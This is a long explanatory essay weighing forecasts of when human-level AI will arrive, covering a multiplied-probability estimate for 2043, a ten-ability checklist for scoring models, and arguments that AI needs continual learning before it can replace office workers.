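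In 2023 Nvidia's leading AI chip, the H100, could do about 10^15 useful FLOP per second and might cost $2.50 an hour in very large quantities. A program that needed 10^20 FLOP per second would need 100,000 chips and cost $250,000 an hour, and one that needed 10^21 would cost $2.5 million an hour. To get the price under $25 an hour, with some money left for training and robots, the authors thought hardware and software together had to improve about 100,000-fold.

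They expected little of this to come from hardware. The computing a dollar buys had been growing by about 27% a year. At that pace it would grow about 38-fold in 15 years, leaving five years to manufacture the chips. Electricity was a further obstacle. A million H100s would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour. Cheap energy alone would not solve the problem, because a hundred million AI workers, each using a million H100s, would need about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

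The authors were therefore almost certain that cheap human-level AI would arrive by 2043 only if the program needed far less computing than their estimate for the brain. They did not know how much less it would need, or whether it might need more, so they divided the possibilities into ten ranges, each ten times higher than the last, from 10^16 or less to 10^25 or more. They gave each range a 10% chance. The table shows how this leads to 16%.

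| Computing per dollar, compared with 2023 | Chance | What $25 an hour buys (FLOP per second) | Chance that the program needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better | 2% | 10^16 | 10% at most |
| 10 times | 50% | 10^17 | 10% |
| 100 times | 40% | 10^18 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 6% | 10^19 | 30% |
| 10,000 times | 2% | 10^20 | 40% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives about 16%. This leaves out cases in which the program would cost almost exactly $25, which is fair if the $25 must also cover training and robots. Including them would raise the figure to about 25%.

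The brain estimate matters because it sets the middle of the spread. Each tenfold reduction in the estimate adds ten percentage points to the probability of this step. Moving the spread down by a factor of 100,000, so that it centres near Carlsmith's best guess, would raise the probability from 16% to about 66%. Sanders later wrote that he could fairly easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate a little, and that one or two factors of ten would add 10 to 20 points.

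There are good reasons to lower the estimate further. Critics pointed out that the computers in self-driving cars do about 10^14 FLOP per second. If driving uses even 1% of the brain, the estimate implies that driving should take at least 10^18 FLOP per second, ten thousand times as much. Sanders called this an excellent argument but wasn't fully convinced, because the cars of 2023 handled unfamiliar roads and odd situations much worse than people did. Perhaps a car that could drive anywhere would need far more computing.

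The price of Astra is newer evidence of the same kind. At OpenAI's launch price, $25 buys 500,000 output tokens. A person typing without a break at 60 words a minute produces roughly 5,000 tokens in an hour, which would cost about 25 cents. An hour's equivalent work by Astra could cost far more, because models often reason at length before they answer and read the same material many times. Reading a 100,000-token document 25 times would also cost $25. But on chips ten times as cost-effective as the H100, $25 an hour would pay for only about a thousandth of the paper's estimate of the brain's computing power.

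Astra doesn't satisfy the condition, because nobody has shown that it can do nearly all valuable work. Its price shows that a program can have very broad abilities while using far less computing than the authors thought the brain uses. Software efficiency has also improved quickly. If the computing needed to run a program at a given level fell by a factor of three a year, the rate Alexander reports for training frontier models, it would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years. The remaining abilities might be much more expensive than those Astra already has, but 16% now looks too low.

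The full forecast remains unlikely even with a higher figure for this step. If this step is given 66%, the product of all ten conditions is 1.6%, and at 80% it is 2.0%.

### Robots, chips and power

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made robots a separate condition because most work is at least partly physical. Without a robot, a program that costs $25 an hour to run would save money only on jobs that can be done entirely electronically and pay more than $25 an hour, which are a small share of the world's jobs.

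The paper estimated that if $10 of the $25 an hour went on the body, and a robot lasted 20,000 working hours, it could cost up to $200,000. That price seemed possible, since Boston Dynamics was selling a four-legged robot for $75,000 and Tesla was talking about a humanoid for as little as $20,000. Making enough robots would be harder. To do a tenth of the world's work, with robots needed for 80% of it, factories would have to make about 40 million a year. The paper put the chance of this at 60%. In 2026, nobody was making humanoid robots on anything like that scale.

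The authors invite readers who think robots are unnecessary to set this condition to 100%, which raises the total from 0.4% to about 0.7%. That change is right for a forecast about software, but it doesn't go far enough. Walking, driving and swimming lessons also helped to lower the first two probabilities, so someone interested only in desk work should raise those as well.

The fifth condition bears most directly on wide availability. A cheap program is of little use to most firms if there are only enough chips to run a few thousand copies. The authors estimated how many wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, it would take to do 10% of the world's work, or about a trillion hours a year. Assuming chips 100 times better than the H100, they estimated that running the programs would take 300,000 to 30 million wafers. Training might take 20,000 to a billion.

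They again treated seven sizes of requirement as equally likely. They thought industry would almost certainly meet the two smallest and would probably meet the third, a million wafers. They gave it about a one in three chance of supplying ten million wafers and 100 large power plants. They gave it almost no chance of meeting the three largest requirements, because a new chip factory takes three to five years to build and depends on equipment that is also slow to make. The seven chances average 46%, which mostly reflects doubt about how much computing AI will need, and to a lesser degree doubt about whether industry can expand.

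That makes it closely related to the cost condition, because an efficient program is both cheaper per hour and easier to supply with chips. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra, which would come from about 2,000 wafers at the authors' figure of 50 chips per wafer. Training a program on 40 times as many would still fall within their smallest category. Running enough copies to do a tenth of the world's work would take far more chips, and Astra's training gives no direct evidence of how many.

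### The five derailments

Each of the last five probabilities is the chance that a particular event won't delay transformative AGI past 2043. Governments might restrict AI as people begin to fear for their jobs, and an early, expensive AGI might advise people to go slowly. China might invade Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. For depressions, the authors assumed that a severe enough one happens once every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years, and that it would have a 50% chance of causing a long enough delay.

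Even a delay of a few years matters in this forecast because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected any success to come shortly before the deadline. If the technology were ready by 2032, industry could lose five years to a war and still finish on time. Someone who gives the early conditions much higher probabilities should therefore raise the probabilities of these later ones too.

Critics also questioned the 70% figure for war. The fifth condition assumes that companies have greatly expanded chip production, and by then much less of it might be in Taiwan. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said their estimate might rely too heavily on where factories were in 2023.

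By late 2026, after the AI executives' joint call for slower development, a deliberate slowdown looked like the most serious of the five dangers. The paper's 70% chance of avoiding one seems reasonable, and might be too high. The other dangers have changed less. No war, pandemic or depression stopped AI development between 2023 and 2026, but those years cover only about a sixth of the forecast period. If the risk were spread evenly over that period, the combined chance of avoiding all three would rise from 60% to about 65%.

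### Whether the probabilities can be multiplied

The most common objection to this method is that almost any event looks unlikely if a forecaster divides it into enough steps and gives each a modest probability. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten equally likely steps must each have a probability of 79% to multiply to 10%, and 93% to multiply to 50%. Most people hesitate to give an uncertain event 93%, so the number of steps can determine the forecast regardless of the evidence.

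Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that ten multiplied probabilities are "almost fated to produce low odds." They argued that the method goes wrong only when the forecaster forgets that later probabilities should depend on earlier successes or overlooks other routes to the goal, and that they had avoided both mistakes.

The first mistake is easy to make when the steps share a cause. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. The chance that all ten succeed is the average of 0.9^10 and 0.3^10, or about 17%. A forecaster who looks at each step separately will correctly give it 60%, the average of 90% and 30%, but multiplying ten of these estimates gives 0.6%, which is too low by a factor of almost 30.

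The multiplication works if the forecaster revises the chances after each success. The first step still has a 60% chance. Success is three times as likely in the easy world as in the hard one, so after it the chance of being in the easy world rises to 75%. The second step then also has a 75% chance, the third 84%, the fourth 88%, and the rest close to 90%. Multiplying these gives the correct 17%. Online shops predict sales the same way, by measuring what share of visitors put something in the basket and what share of those go on to pay. They avoid the mistake because they can count the people who reached each stage. For AI, the forecaster has to imagine a world that has already passed several stages, without being influenced too much by the present one.

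The authors adjusted for this in places. They wrote that their estimate for chips and power would have been substantially lower if they had not assumed success in the earlier steps, and that they had raised their estimates of the risks from regulation and war because AGI would be so disruptive. Shared causes don't always raise the overall probability, since success at one step can make another harder. But the adjustments seem incomplete. Their risk of an economic depression in a world on its way to transformative AGI is the same as the historical rate they started from, even though such a world would presumably have a good deal of investment and growth. The war estimate has a similar problem. Both suggest that the authors' own beliefs imply a probability higher than 0.4%, though not how much higher.

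The second mistake is overlooking other routes. Multiplying ten probabilities treats failure at any one step as fatal, but often it only makes the other steps harder. More computing can make up for a weaker algorithm, and people could do the physical part of a job while a program does the planning. The authors replied that their steps are general enough to allow for different technologies. The cost step does this well, since its calculation combines many levels of hardware and software. Their only firm technical assumption is that AI will run on ordinary transistors, and they put the chance of a replacement arriving in time at less than 1%.

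The list also has five ways for events to slow AI down and none for events to speed it up. One critic suggested adding an international race, an investment boom and scientific breakthroughs by an early, expensive AGI. If each had a 5% chance of making AI meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, their combined chance would be about 14%. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%. Those percentages are guesses too, and only a very large speedup would be enough if AI would otherwise be decades late. However, Sanders agreed that the forecast had set aside no probability for such events, and that doing so would be "very reasonable" and would give much higher numbers.

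He still defended the low estimate, mainly because 20 years is such a short time to build factories and collect training data. Asked about 2053, he guessed about 3%. The paper's figure for 2100 is 41%, so he and Allyn-Feuer thought AI could take over most work, but they expected a long delay between the first human-level program and that takeover.

The separate steps are probably more useful than the total, because a reader can change them and see which definition each change affects. Suppose someone in late 2026 raised the algorithms step to 90% and the steps for learning, cost, and chips and power to 80% each, and left the rest unchanged. The chance of human-level software at under $25 an hour would then be 58%, before accounting for derailments. The chance of also having enough chips and power to run it on a large scale, with no derailment, would be 17%. Requiring robots as well would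 lower that to 10%.

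## A checklist of ten mental abilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a single probability, 60%, for finding all the algorithms that human-level AI still needs. Other researchers have listed the missing pieces, so that they can judge how hard each one is and notice when someone solves it. In October 2025, for example, researchers divided human-level intelligence into ten mental abilities and scored AI models on each.

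### Bach's list of unfinished steps

Joscha Bach made an earlier list in a conversation with Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Grace (2016) reports in *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI* that he thought researchers would have to understand how a mind represents things, and how its parts fit together, before they could build human-level AI. He estimated that they still had to understand between 12 and 200 regularities "like backpropagation." He based this range on the gaps researchers already knew about and on the complexity of the genome, presumably because the genome limits how much inborn design a brain can have.

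This estimate is hard to turn into a date. At one regularity a year from 2015, the year of the conversation, researchers would finish in 2027 if there were 12 and in 2215 if there were 200. The estimate is also hard to check, because nobody can say how many of the regularities researchers have understood since then. Developers have built far more capable models without settling how a mind represents things, which is evidence against Bach's view that the understanding must come first. The evidence is not decisive, since these models may still fall short of human level. The later list uses abilities because it is easier to check what a program can do than what researchers understand.

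### The ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult." Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His 32 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, who later doubted that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

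Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving people many mental tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major IQ tests now follow the theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16. The omissions, which include smell and touch, make sense for a forecast about software.

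Each of the ten abilities is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | School exams in science and history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Proofreading a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Competition algebra | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a set of patterns | 0% | 7% |
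| Working memory | Answering questions about a film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Recognising a shape after a rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech over noise | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

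Long-term memory storage, for example, is worth ten points. Four are for linking previously unrelated things, such as a face and a name, three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three are for reproducing something exactly. In one test, the examiner gives the model a new 3,000-word story, then 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the plot and the characters' motives. In another, the model has to recall a list of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy. The examiner must ask the questions in a new session, with outside tools such as internet search switched off, so the model can't look back at the story. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part.

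Full marks are harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. On one test of reasoning, a model must do as well as the top 10% of people. Another test, of mentally rotating and folding objects, has a pass mark of 80%, and people average about 82% on it, according to Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench*, so many people would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything they test, rather than a typical graduate. A model could plausibly match most educated adults while scoring well below 100%.

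### Khoja and Hiscott's forecast

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and the writer Laura Hiscott used it to make a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They went through the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and asked how big an advance each would take. They called ordinary, incremental research and engineering "business as usual." A "standard breakthrough" is an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the whole field, as did the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

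They expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they thought would probably take one standard breakthrough but not a paradigm shift. Bach, by contrast, had expected at least a dozen major discoveries.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If no such model has been released by the end of 2028, his figures imply a 60% chance that one will be in the following two years. A model that a company kept to itself would not count. But the forecast sets no limit on price, so it could come true before most firms could afford the model.

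A model with full marks for everything else would score only 90% if it got zero for long-term memory storage, and it would need more than five of the ten points for memory storage to score above 95%. If it lost three points elsewhere, it would need more than eight. Khoja's forecast is therefore largely a forecast about this one ability. His 50% can't be higher than the chance he gives developers of largely solving memory storage by the end of 2028. For example, if they have an 80% chance of closing the other gaps once they have solved it, the chance of solving it must be 62.5%, because 62.5% × 80% = 50%.

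Memory storage also seems to be the gap whose timing is hardest to predict. Khoja and Hiscott call it the most uncertain, and base their optimism on the attention it gets from AI companies and on ideas their leaders have mentioned. Neither is strong evidence for when it will be solved. A trend in test scores would be better evidence, but both models scored zero, so there is no trend yet.

### Vision, physics, spatial memory and false recall

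The other gaps make up 33 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost. Khoja and Hiscott expect faster models to close the seven-point gap in speed. They think hearing has lagged mainly because the large companies have not made it a priority, since a startup called Sesame AI had much better voice models than those companies did.

They also single out visual reasoning, intuitive physics, spatial memory and false recall in their conclusion. The last column of the table shows how many points a model loses for each test if it fails only that one.

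| Gap | Test | 2025 results | Pass mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | SPACE | GPT-4o 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% | above 80% | 2 |
| Intuitive physics | IntPhys 2 | Best models slightly above chance | above 85% | 2 |
| Spatial memory | MindCube | GPT-4o 38.8%, GPT-5 59.7% | above 90% | 1 |
| False recall | SimpleQA | GPT-5 invented answers to over 30% | under 5% | 4 |

SPACE tests spatial reasoning, and people average 88.9% on the part that the Center for AI Safety used. GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o and scored 27 percentage points higher. At that rate, models would have reached the pass mark early in 2026. This projection assumes a straight line through only two results, but it supports the view that no new idea is necessary. To earn the two points, a model must also pass four other tests, which include reading clock faces and charts.

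Better vision would probably raise scores for reasoning too. The definition includes puzzles in which the model has to work out the rule behind a set of patterns, and models seem to have had more trouble seeing such puzzles than reasoning about them. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the same puzzles as text instead of pictures. An engineer also found that enlarging the puzzles in an early version of ARC-AGI made models do much worse, although the logic was unchanged.

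IntPhys 2 tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. The case that ordinary engineering will be enough is much weaker here, because the best models of 2025 scored barely above chance. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that understanding the physical world may take more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, and that large gains on this test would not surprise them. They may be right, but they have no trend to support this. Even if LeCun is right, a model could score 98% on the definition without understanding physics in this sense, so the forecast does not depend on which side is correct.

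MindCube tests whether a model can work out from a few views of a scene where things are, including things that are out of sight, or how the scene would look from somewhere else. People get about 95% on one part of the test, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o. At that rate, models would reach the pass mark around the middle of 2027.

SimpleQA consists of very specific factual questions that the model must answer from memory, and it often does best to admit that it doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude models gave false answers much less often than GPT-5, though still somewhat more often than people. Khoja and Hiscott reasonably take this as a sign that the problem is solvable. But the pass mark counts only false answers, so a model could pass by refusing every question, although it would lose points for general knowledge if it did the same there. A low rate of false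 answers is useful to a business only if the model also answers most of its questions.

Together, these four tests affect nine points, one fewer than memory storage does. A model that failed SPACE, IntPhys 2 and MindCube but was otherwise perfect could still score 95%, just short of Khoja's threshold.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In July, Epoch AI still described frontier models as far below people on MindCube. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 89.4% on *Vision Evals* (2026), a set of five visual tasks from Roboflow, a company that sells vision software. The model came first in counting, reading text in images and reasoning. Earlier models were typically weak at counting objects, so this result fits the forecast of steady improvement in vision. But the tasks differ from those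 in SPACE, so we can't tell from this score whether the model would pass SPACE.

Astra has probably gained at least one more point. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and abandon it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra did very well. Khoja has not changed his dates, but he added a note to his essay with Hiscott saying that the latest models made him "more confident" in those dates.

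### Equal weights and misleading averages

The theory of human intelligence behind the checklist does not set weights for the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each one 10% because they did not know which matter most, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reasoning might deserve more weight because people's scores for on-the-spot reasoning are a good guide to their performance on other mental tests, but the researchers say this may not be true of AI.

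Different weights could change the results greatly. If memory storage made up 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. At 2%, it would score 62%, and a later model could pass 95% without being able to form lasting memories, so Khoja's forecast might come true years earlier. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory to build another measure of generality, with half the weight on sensing and movement. A program that could do neither would score at most 50%, however good it was at desk work. The theory therefore doesn't determine how close a model is to AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the weights and the rule for combining them.

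An average can also hide a weakness that makes a system much less useful. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a model with 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits badly with adding up the scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the problem by trying other kinds of average. It argues that an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole. One average that penalises weakness is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Suppose a model scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on the other. Its ordinary average is 91%, but its geometric mean is 79%. If any score is zero, as GPT-5's is for memory storage, the geometric mean is zero.

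The choice of average therefore affects current scores enormously but makes little difference to Khoja's forecast, because a model that averages 95% has few serious weaknesses. A model with full marks for the other nine abilities needs just over 50% for memory storage to pass 95% on the ordinary average, and about 60% on the geometric mean.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as memory. Developers already compensate for missing memory by putting large amounts of past material in the context window, and for false recall by letting models search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions." They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't work for jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. But a firm that uses a model has no reason to care where the memory is stored, as long as it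 works.

The ban on outside tools rules out searching the internet, but it is less clear whether it also rules out a model keeping its own notes and reading them in the next session. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists the conditions for memory tests among the choices evaluators still have to make. Those conditions could affect scores a good deal, just as the software around Astra affected its score on ARC-AGI-3. If evaluators accept notes, a model might earn some of the points for memory storage without the breakthrough Khoja and Hiscott expect to be necessary.

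### Training for the test

A company that knows what is on a test can train its model on very similar questions, so that the score overstates the model's ability. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using new ones of the same kind. They also keep two sets of their pattern puzzles private. More importantly, they define each ability by a type of task, and they usually treat a pass on a published test as necessary but not sufficient. A model that passed SPACE but could not find its way through an unfamiliar maze would not get full marks for vision.

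This flexibility is useful because published tests quickly become too easy. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 review of AI, found that models reach top scores within months on tests that their designers expected to last for years. An examiner can replace an outdated test with a better one and keep the definition.

But it also makes the score less objective. Many of the tasks have no fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to give different scores. Near Khoja's threshold, a difference of two or three points would determine whether his forecast had come true. He would need to name the examiner, or at least the tests, to make the forecast as easy to settle as the Metaculus questions.

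### Scores and jobs

Most of the tests are much shorter and simpler than professional work. A model earns full marks for science by getting top grades in two of physics, chemistry and biology on exams designed for American school pupils. Planning is worth one point, and one example problem is to arrange a two-week trip to three cities. Apart from the memory tests, little in the definition requires a model to keep working towards a goal for days. A model could presumably score 100% without being ready to run a legal case or a research project, although with a good long-term memory it might learn to.

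A model could also do a lot of paid work with a much lower score. GPT-5 lost seven points on speed, partly because it was slow at tasks involving images, sounds or a mouse, which hardly matters for drafting a contract.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring the abilities of an educated person, not economic value, and point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They don't claim to predict which jobs AI will take over. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI," for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. They also think some important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, such as a system that carries out all of AI research by itself. Such a system might need deep skill in programming and experiment design but not a sense of rhythm, which the definition counts for one point.

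## The argument that AI must first learn on the job

Khoja and Hiscott count long-term memory storage as one gap among many, though the one most likely to need a breakthrough. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers and company heads, gave a much larger role to a closely related ability called continual learning, which means retaining what is learned from new experience after training without losing earlier knowledge. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that people are useful at work mainly because they keep getting better at it, and that AI will not replace many office workers until it can do the same. By November 2026, he still thought models lacked continual learning, but he expected superintelligence by 2030.

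### Patel's argument in 2025

Patel thinks an employee's raw intelligence matters less than the ability to build context, examine failures and pick up small improvements through practice. His own video editors became very good by noticing what he liked and what his audience responded to, without anyone having to design a training course for each part of the job.

Models did not improve in this way. Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. These are short tasks that involve only language, and he rated the results five out of ten. Models could learn within a session. After he corrected the first few paragraphs of an essay, a model would make good suggestions for the next paragraph. But none of this carried over to the next session. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first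 mistake and giving the next pupil written instructions on what went wrong.

He also saw no good way around the problem. A developer can train a model further on a particular skill by giving it practice problems that a computer can mark. But someone would have to create these problems for every small part of every job, and human employees don't need anything like that.

Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared, although AI would have taken over many individual tasks. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had said on Patel's podcast that white-collar work would be automated within five years even if progress stalled.

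Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person. He gave a fairly thin reason for the date, which was that seven years is a long time in AI and GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. He expected the consequences to be large, because copies of one model working in different jobs could combine what they learned. He also thought the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply after 2030, when companies could no longer increase training compute more than fourfold a year.

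The claim about employees fits some jobs better than others. In a reply to Patel, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that models were limited at most useful tasks by something other than their inability to learn on the job. In software engineering, the models of mid-2025 could not match people given three hours, which is too short for much learning on the job. The models usually failed because they became confused or managed the task badly. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary further training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that no company had yet made such training easy. Patel's experience is good evidence that models made poor employees in 2025, but weaker evidence that the lack of continual learning was the main reason.

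### Karpathy's estimate of a decade

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, estimated that it would take about ten years to develop AI agents that a firm could employ like an intern. An agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy named continual learning as one of several gaps. He also thought that models were not intelligent enough and were poor at operating a computer.

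Karpathy based the figure on about 15 years of watching predictions in AI succeed or fail. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and he said "it just feels like a decade to me." Patel's title applies the estimate to AGI, although he had asked about agents. Karpathy's experience gives his intuition some weight, but nobody can check it step by step.

His one detailed example came from nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines he had just written that covers every stage of building a small chatbot. He had written his own routine for coordinating eight GPUs, and coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. The standard method was so common in their training data that they misinterpreted his code. A human colleague would probably have needed only one explanation. The code was in the model's context when this happened, so better memory between sessions would not have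 prevented the failure.

### A first month at work, method by method

Suppose a building firm hires a bookkeeper. In her first month she learns that one supplier sends every invoice twice and that the owner wants fuel costs divided by project. She also learns to judge which expense claims to question before paying them, though nobody has written down how.

A model with fixed weights and no other help would retain nothing from its first nineteen working days. Even if it could answer far more questions about tax law than the bookkeeper, it would still pay the supplier twice.

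The simplest remedy is to keep the whole month in the context window. As a model reads, it computes and stores a set of numbers for each token, so it can use exact details later. Karpathy compares this to working memory, and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. By Patel's figures, Llama 3, an open-weight model, stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much. This helps explain why a model may describe a book only roughly from memory but answer well when it has the chapter in its context.

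Keeping so much detail takes a lot of memory. If the job involves 50,000 tokens of emails, invoices and corrections a day, 20 working days produce a million tokens. At 320 kilobytes each, they would fill 320 gigabytes of memory for one employee. Newer designs can reduce the memory needed, but the second month would add another million tokens. Long contexts also make models less accurate. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that performance can drop sharply as the text gets longer, even within a model's stated limit, and that it also depends on where the relevant passage appears in the text.

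Some agents therefore replace older material with a summary when the context fills up. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes undid an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the improvement.

Another method is to have the model write notes in a file or database, which software searches when a new task arrives. This suits the duplicate invoices very well, and staff can read, correct or delete the note. But the search may miss the note when a duplicate arrives, and if the supplier fixes its billing in the third week, the note becomes wrong. The judgement about expense claims is the hardest to store, because the bookkeeper may be unable to put it into words.

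Notes can still be quite useful. A sponsor's message on the page for Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes how his team uses an agent called Grok Bot, which reads the transcript of each rough cut and suggests edits and clips based on a file of Patel's preferences. An advertisement is poor evidence of how well the agent works, but the tasks are much like those that had frustrated Patel a year earlier.

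The remaining method is to update the weights, for example by training the model every week on that week's corrected accounts. The model might then learn the bookkeeper's judgement without anyone describing it, and it wouldn't need to look anything up. Karpathy suspects that people do something similar in their sleep, when the brain turns the day's events into lasting changes. He suggests that each user might have a small set of extra weights for this purpose.

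The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old skills. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by a single weight, which needs to be 2 for an old task and 3 for a new one. Training on the new task alone moves the weight to 3, so the model gets the old task wrong. A large network has billions of weights, so some setting of them could probably do both tasks. But if the developer trains it only on a new task, such as expense claims, the training measures only errors on that task, and nothing steers the weights towards a setting that does both. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites studies in which models trained on a series of new tasks became worse at reasoning and reading comprehension.

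Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples into the training or by changing only a small add-on to the model. But the software may apply the wrong add-on, and several may conflict when developers merge them. Updates are also hard to reverse. If the model learned from a fraudulent claim that someone had approved by mistake, the firm would have no single record to delete. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) asks what happens to such learning when a new model replaces the old one every couple of months. Developers generally can't transfer changes in the old model's weights to the new one, though they can transfer a file of notes.

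### Experiments with notes and with old experience

In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce tested how long an agent could keep working with written notes and no change to its weights. They gave it ten days to reproduce a published AI research result, with a person checking in once a day. A clock woke the agent at intervals. Each time, it read its files, decided what to do next, and had to record the state of the project before it could stop. It woke 211 times and lost its context 47 times, but it kept track of the project and reproduced the result. It referred 25 matters to the person.

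Notes written early in the project changed what the agent did later, though not always. Once, a helper program watching a job stopped before the job did, which left expensive computers idle. Every helper's instructions then included a rule against this, but it happened again. The problem ended only when the software around the model prevented helpers from stopping early.

Nijkamp and colleagues call this accumulation rather than learning, and describe their project as an existence proof. It shows that notes can get an agent through one long task with a measurable goal, but not that they would give an agent a feel for expense claims. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a more informative test, in which researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with its memory and again after a reset. The difference in performance measures how much its experience helped.

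The result that the Salesforce agent reproduced is relevant to updating weights. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Models of two sizes learned from attempts made by older versions of themselves. Training collapsed at both sizes when the attempts were too old, but a statistical correction for the difference between the old and current versions kept it stable. A bookkeeping model that the firm updated every night might have the same problem, because an accountant could find a mistake that the model had made 20 versions earlier. The result suggests that this problem is manageable, although it comes from training for agent tasks and not from a job.

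### Data efficiency

Yarrow Bouchard, who has written about AI forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it is harder to get models to learn from less experience (data efficiency) than to get them to keep learning after release (continual learning). A model could learn throughout its working life and still fall far short of AGI if it learned thousands of times more slowly than people do. One of Bouchard's examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned from 971,000 recorded human games, or roughly 18 years of continuous play, and then practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years.

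Suppose the bookkeeper can learn which claims to question from 20 corrections, which she receives over a month, and a model needs 2,500 times as many, a ratio that Bouchard uses as an illustration. One firm would take more than 200 years to supply the 50,000 corrections the model needs, but 10,000 firms pooling theirs would take about a week. The model could then learn what a suspicious claim usually looks like, but other firms' corrections could not teach it what this particular owner finds suspicious.

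Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that the gap is real, since models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any person hears or reads. But in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he guesses that the gap probably doesn't matter. He sees training as partly like human learning and partly like evolution, which gives people a head start. Once trained, a model with a context of a million tokens is very good at adapting to the material in that context.

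GPT-6 Astra's efficiency in unfamiliar games supports Amodei's view. AlphaStar started with random weights, so its training is weak evidence of how much experience a broadly trained model needs to learn something new. But learning a small game with clear rules is still very different from learning an owner's unstated preferences. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people." According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI will probably need new paradigms to close that gap.

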